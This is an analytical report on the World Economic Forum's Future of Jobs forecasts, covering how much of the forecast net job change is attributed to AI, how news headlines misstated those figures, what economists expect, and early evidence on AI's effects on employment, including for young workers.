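The WEF does not appear to have published a systematic comparison of its forecast job totals with later employment, and there seems to be no independent one. In 2018 it said that one purpose of its second survey was to "reassess its 2016 findings", but it did this by asking employers for new expectations. It attributed the more positive result to businesses understanding the opportunities of technology much better, and did not consider whether the 2016 forecast had been too gloomy.

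The contents of the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* (2018) list a chapter called "A Look to the Recent Past". The WEF produced it with LinkedIn, whose data, according to the press release, show which roles had recently been emerging and declining. The data are useful background, but they don't measure how accurate the earlier forecasts were. The 2023 comparison of task shares comes closest to doing that. The key findings of the 2027 edition again compare new answers with those from the previous survey, for example on skills and training.

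The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projects American employment ten years ahead, by industry and occupation, and later publishes evaluations of its projections. Its economists check whether they got the direction and size of changes right, and whether their projections were more accurate than simply extending past trends. The Bureau's projection for 2016, made before the financial crisis, was too high by millions of jobs.

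The Bureau is much better equipped than the WEF, but it also gets totals wrong when a recession intervenes. However, users of its projections can see how large its errors have been and in which occupations. The WEF could report its errors too, at least for the occupations it names most often. It would need to define those occupations the same way in each edition and publish how many people worked in each at the start of the forecast period, as it did for broad job families in 2016. It could also ask companies that answer its survey more than once what happened to the roles they had expected to grow or shrink.

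## What do the net-jobs headlines say about AI?

Very little of the net job gain forecast in the last two editions comes from AI. In 2025 the World Economic Forum attributed 11 million new jobs and 9 million displaced jobs to AI and information processing, a net gain of 2 million out of 78 million. In the 2027 edition, AI accounts for 0.4 million out of 89 million. Some news outlets still credited AI with the whole gain both times, and others blamed robots for the whole net loss in 2016.

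### AI's part of the total

| | 2025, all causes | 2025, AI and information processing | 2027, all causes | 2027, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 170 million | 11 million (6%) | 217 million | about 19 million (9%) |
| Jobs displaced | 92 million | 9 million (10%) | 128 million | about 18 million (14%) |
| Net change | +78 million | +2 million (3%) | +89 million | +0.4 million (0.4%) |

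*Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) gives the 2027 figures for AI as 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. The net gain is 0.4 million rather than one million because both figures are rounded. Employers now expect AI to disrupt more jobs than they expected two years ago, but to produce a smaller net gain. The jobs created and displaced together make up about 2.5% of the implied total of jobs covered, compared with 1.7% in 2025, when the category also included other information processing.

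Before 2025, the WEF does not seem to have published an estimate of how many jobs AI would add or cut. In 2023 it instead reported that half of companies expected AI to add jobs and a quarter expected it to cut them.

All of these numbers are based on employers' opinions about causes. The WEF asked employers which of their roles were growing and shrinking, then which trends were responsible. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing companies that use it with similar ones that don't, and employers answering a questionnaire can only guess at the result. Suppose a bank closes branches because customers use its app, and also installs an AI chatbot. Its managers could blame the lost teller jobs on wider digital access, on AI or on both. The number of job losses attributed to AI would depend on their choice, even though the total would be the same.

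The robotics figures show how unstable these attributions are. In 2025 the WEF forecast that robots and autonomous systems would cause the largest net job loss, at 5 million. Two years later, TechCentral.ie reports a net gain of almost 2 million from automation and robotics. Robots probably didn't change enough in two years to explain the difference. It is more likely that different employers answered the survey or that the WEF defined the category differently.

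The attributions also leave much of the total unexplained. The net effects the WEF's 2025 chapter gives for individual trends add up to roughly 34 million jobs, and the trends without figures look too small to account for the other 44 million. The WEF says a combination of many trends drives growth in some large occupations, such as delivery drivers and building workers. AI may contribute to that growth, but the published numbers don't show how much.

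### How the headlines changed the meaning

In 2016 the WEF's report attributed the net loss of 5.1 million jobs to "disruptive labour market changes", which included demographic and economic changes as well as new technology. Reuters' *Robots Will Replace 5 Million Workers By 2020*, as copied on an American discussion forum, kept that phrase in its first sentence and mentioned robots and AI only as examples. Its headline named only robots, as did Mic's *Robots Will Replace Over 5 Million Workers by 2020*. Fortune (2016) attributed the loss to technological change in general.

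The employers surveyed, by contrast, expected AI to have little effect by 2020 and were fairly positive about robotics, which they linked to growth in engineering jobs. Two-thirds of the jobs forecast to be displaced were in offices, where few robots are used.

The WEF was partly responsible for the headlines blaming robots. The full title of its press release called the five million jobs "the real challenge of the Fourth Industrial Revolution". WEF founder Klaus Schwab uses that term for the combined effect of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other new technologies. Journalists shortened it to robots, and the short version lasted. Even Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, referred to five million jobs lost "from AI-robots" while dismissing the forecast in a slide in *AI, Robotics and the Future of Work* (Atkinson,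 2017).

Two years later the WEF went further, announcing in the title of a press release that the "robot revolution" would create 58 million net new jobs. Center for Jobs' *Machines will create 58 million more jobs than they displace by 2022* was therefore a fair summary of the WEF's claim. Since 2023 the WEF's totals have included jobs from many causes besides technology, but some journalists still attribute the totals to technology alone.

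For the 2025 edition, the press made the mistake. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), does not mention AI in its title, and its first line attributes the jobs to trends in "technology, economy, demographics and the green transition". A news article reposted as Kowatek's *AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030* credited AI with all 170 million new jobs and all 92 million lost ones, which made AI's net gain 39 times too large. TechRadar's *AI might end up creating more jobs than it ends* made the same mistake.

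CNN accurately highlighted that about 40% of companies planned to cut staff because of AI. In its press release, the WEF said that 41% of employers plan to reduce their workforce as AI automates certain tasks. The reposted article presented its numbers as a more balanced picture than CNN's.

The day after the 2027 edition came out, The Avenue Mail's *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026) repeated the mistake. The World Economic Forum attributes these totals to five macrotrends, only one of which is technology, and separately describes AI's net effect as "comparatively small". The Indian newspaper overstated the jobs created by AI by a factor of about 11, the jobs displaced by a factor of 7 and the net gain by a factor of more than 200. It also reported displaced jobs as displaced workers.

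Other outlets separated AI's effect from the total. THISDAY's headline, *AI to Create 19m New Jobs, Eliminate 18m Others Globally by 2032* (2026), gave only AI's share, and Tilo's *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (2026) covered AI's small net effect in its own section. In 2016, confusing the two made technology look worse for jobs than employers expected, and in 2025 and 2027 it made AI look much better.

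### What a net figure leaves out

Even an accurate headline about AI's net effect would rest on a gain of 0.4 million jobs, which is too close to zero for a survey like this to show whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys. If AI created just 3% fewer jobs than employers expect by 2032, its net effect would be negative. The total gain of 89 million is less sensitive to such errors, since the number of jobs created would have to be 41% lower to erase it.

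In a net figure, one person's new job also cancels out another person's lost job. The 2027 forecast includes 12 million more agricultural workers and 11 million fewer cashiers, a net gain of one million. But a city cashier is unlikely to take a farm job, and may not live in the same country as the new jobs. The forecast losses differ between countries too. According to The Avenue Mail, employers in India expect the number of data-entry clerks to fall by 35%, compared with 25% worldwide.

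The net figure also does not show how long people go without work. A clerk's job lost in 2028 and a nursing job created in 2032 cancel out in the forecast, even if the clerk is unemployed for those four years.

The WEF accepts most of this. It publishes jobs created and displaced alongside the net change, and it introduces the 2027 edition by saying that one in seven workers "risk being left behind". Gibson quotes Sriram Gutta, who heads the centre that produces the report, as saying that "many people in declining roles have the fewest options". Gutta proposes that employers and governments widen access to training.

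For the first time, the WEF has also mapped how workers could move from shrinking occupations to growing ones. The results support the critics:

- Of the roles most similar to a declining role, 44% are themselves declining.
- About six in ten routes from a declining role to a growing one lead into a different job family.
- More than half of growing roles combine three or more broad groups of skills, compared with 14% of declining roles.

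Cashiers have the largest expected job loss, and employers don't expect any similar role in the survey to grow. Web developers and software testers have much better options. The map may still overstate workers' options, because similar skills don't help much if the new job is far away or pays less.

Training is the other part of the WEF's reply. Employers expect 64 out of every 100 workers to need training by 2032. They plan to train 31 for their current jobs and to retrain and redeploy 19, and think the remaining 14 are unlikely to get the training they need. In 2025 the number unlikely to get it was 11, which the WEF said put more than 120 million workers at risk of redundancy. On the larger base implied for 2027, 14 in 100 would be about 210 million.

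Redeploying 19 in 100 workers may not be enough, even though employers expect to displace only about 8.5% of jobs. A supermarket, for example, has little reason to train its cashiers as nurses for a hospital. Most employers think training takes at least six months to cover its cost, according to Gibson, so they will probably favour people who are likely to stay. Governments would have to pay for many moves between industries.

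### What economists expect

Two early critics thought the WEF's figures caused too much alarm. In 2016, writing for CEPR, a left-leaning research group in Washington, the economist Dean Baker criticised the Washington Post for using the 5.1 million figure in an article about robots in fast-food restaurants. Baker pointed out that replacing workers with robots means productivity growth. If robots had been replacing workers quickly, output per worker should have been rising quickly, but productivity growth had been very slow for a decade and negative for the previous two years.

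Atkinson called the WEF's forecast and others like it "inconsequential or wrong", because the predicted net loss of five million jobs was only 0.25% of the total. That percentage assumes about two billion workers. As a share of the 516 million workers for whom the WEF had a net figure, the loss was 1%, which is still small enough to support Atkinson's point.

In *False Alarmism* (2017), Atkinson's think tank, ITIF, used American census data on occupations since 1850 to judge whether technology had added or removed jobs in each occupation and decade. Technology directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade up to 2010. It came closest to replacing them in the 1950s, when it created 83 jobs for every 100 it eliminated. Total employment still grew, because higher productivity lowered prices or raised wages, and people spent the extra money on other things. The fastest-growing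 occupations of the 1960s included janitors, maids and secretaries.

Employers' answers leave out most of these indirect gains, so the true net effect of AI could be better than 0.4 million jobs. But even without most of those gains, employers expect AI to create slightly more jobs than it displaces, and ITIF found no decade in which technology did that. The comparison is rough, because ITIF used its own judgement to sort the causes and employers may count jobs that come from their own growth. Still, it gives reason to suspect that employers are too hopeful about the jobs AI will create directly.

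The indirect gains depend on people having money to spend. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) argues that growth in other sectors can more than make up for jobs lost to technology, but only if governments and central banks maintain demand. Baker made a similar argument in 2016 and suggested public spending and shorter working hours.

Most economists are now less sure that AI will follow the old pattern. MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published the views of 16 economists in June 2026, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. A poll of a standing panel better shows how common each view is. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter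 disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Eric Maskin of Harvard expected many jobs to be lost but added that "we don't know yet how many new ones will be created".

The same economists were more worried about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. The WEF's job counts would not show such an effect, because a job counts the same whatever it pays.

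Forecasters looking only a year ahead lean towards small losses. In a 2026 panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. On average, the panel forecast that unemployment would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points over that year.

Over longer periods, some economists expect much larger losses than the WEF's employers do. In a study published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the share of American adults who would be working or looking for work, depending on how fast AI improves. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives median forecasts for 2050 of 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress, down from 62.6% in 2025. The share falls even with slow progress, probably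 because the population is ageing. The range for rapid progress was 45.5% to 61.0%.

Such losses may not show up in the unemployment rate, because people who retire early or give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. In the same study, the median economist expected a rate of 5% to 6% in 2030 however fast AI improved, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

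A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traces the disagreement to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear. It places the economist Anton Korinek among "the alarmed" and Acemoglu among "the patient". The employers the WEF surveys implicitly answer both questions, but with a single number rather than the range that economists give. The WEF's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) describes businesses as divided over AI and presents four scenarios for jobs in 2030, without choosing one.

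### What has happened to employment so far

Studies of whole labour markets have found little effect from AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. In the United States, Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than during the spread of the internet.

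Results for young workers are more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot easily explain the gap. But higher interest rates or a correction after the 2021 hiring boom could still have hurt young programmers more than other staff.

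Employment can fall among young workers while total employment stays stable, because young workers in occupations exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce. The WEF does not forecast employment by age, so its figures would not show this change. According to Tilo, 49% of employers in the 2027 survey said that early-career talent was becoming more strategically important, which fits poorly with the payroll data. Employers may want young people with AI skills but need fewer young people overall.

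Counts of layoffs are lower still. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 60,000 a year. If AI displaced the same share of American jobs as the WEF's 2025 forecast predicted for the jobs it covers, it would displace about 240,000 a year. The 2027 forecast implies about 380,000. Layoffs are only one way a job can disappear, so the gap does not refute the WEF. All of these numbers are tiny next to the roughly five million American jobs that end each month for any reason, so even a correct forecast would barely show up in the national totals.

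Goldman also estimated that construction work linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend. Subtracting the layoffs leaves a net gain of 111,000. But Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and few of the people who lost those jobs are likely to have moved into construction.

The Danish data end in 2024 and the first payroll results end in mid-2025, before companies had the AI agents they use now, so both are weak evidence about the years to 2030 or 2032. The payroll data already raise doubts about one forecast, though. In 2025 employers expected software developers to be among the fastest-growing occupations, but the number of developers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll data had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. The forecast can still come true if companies hire enough experienced developers.
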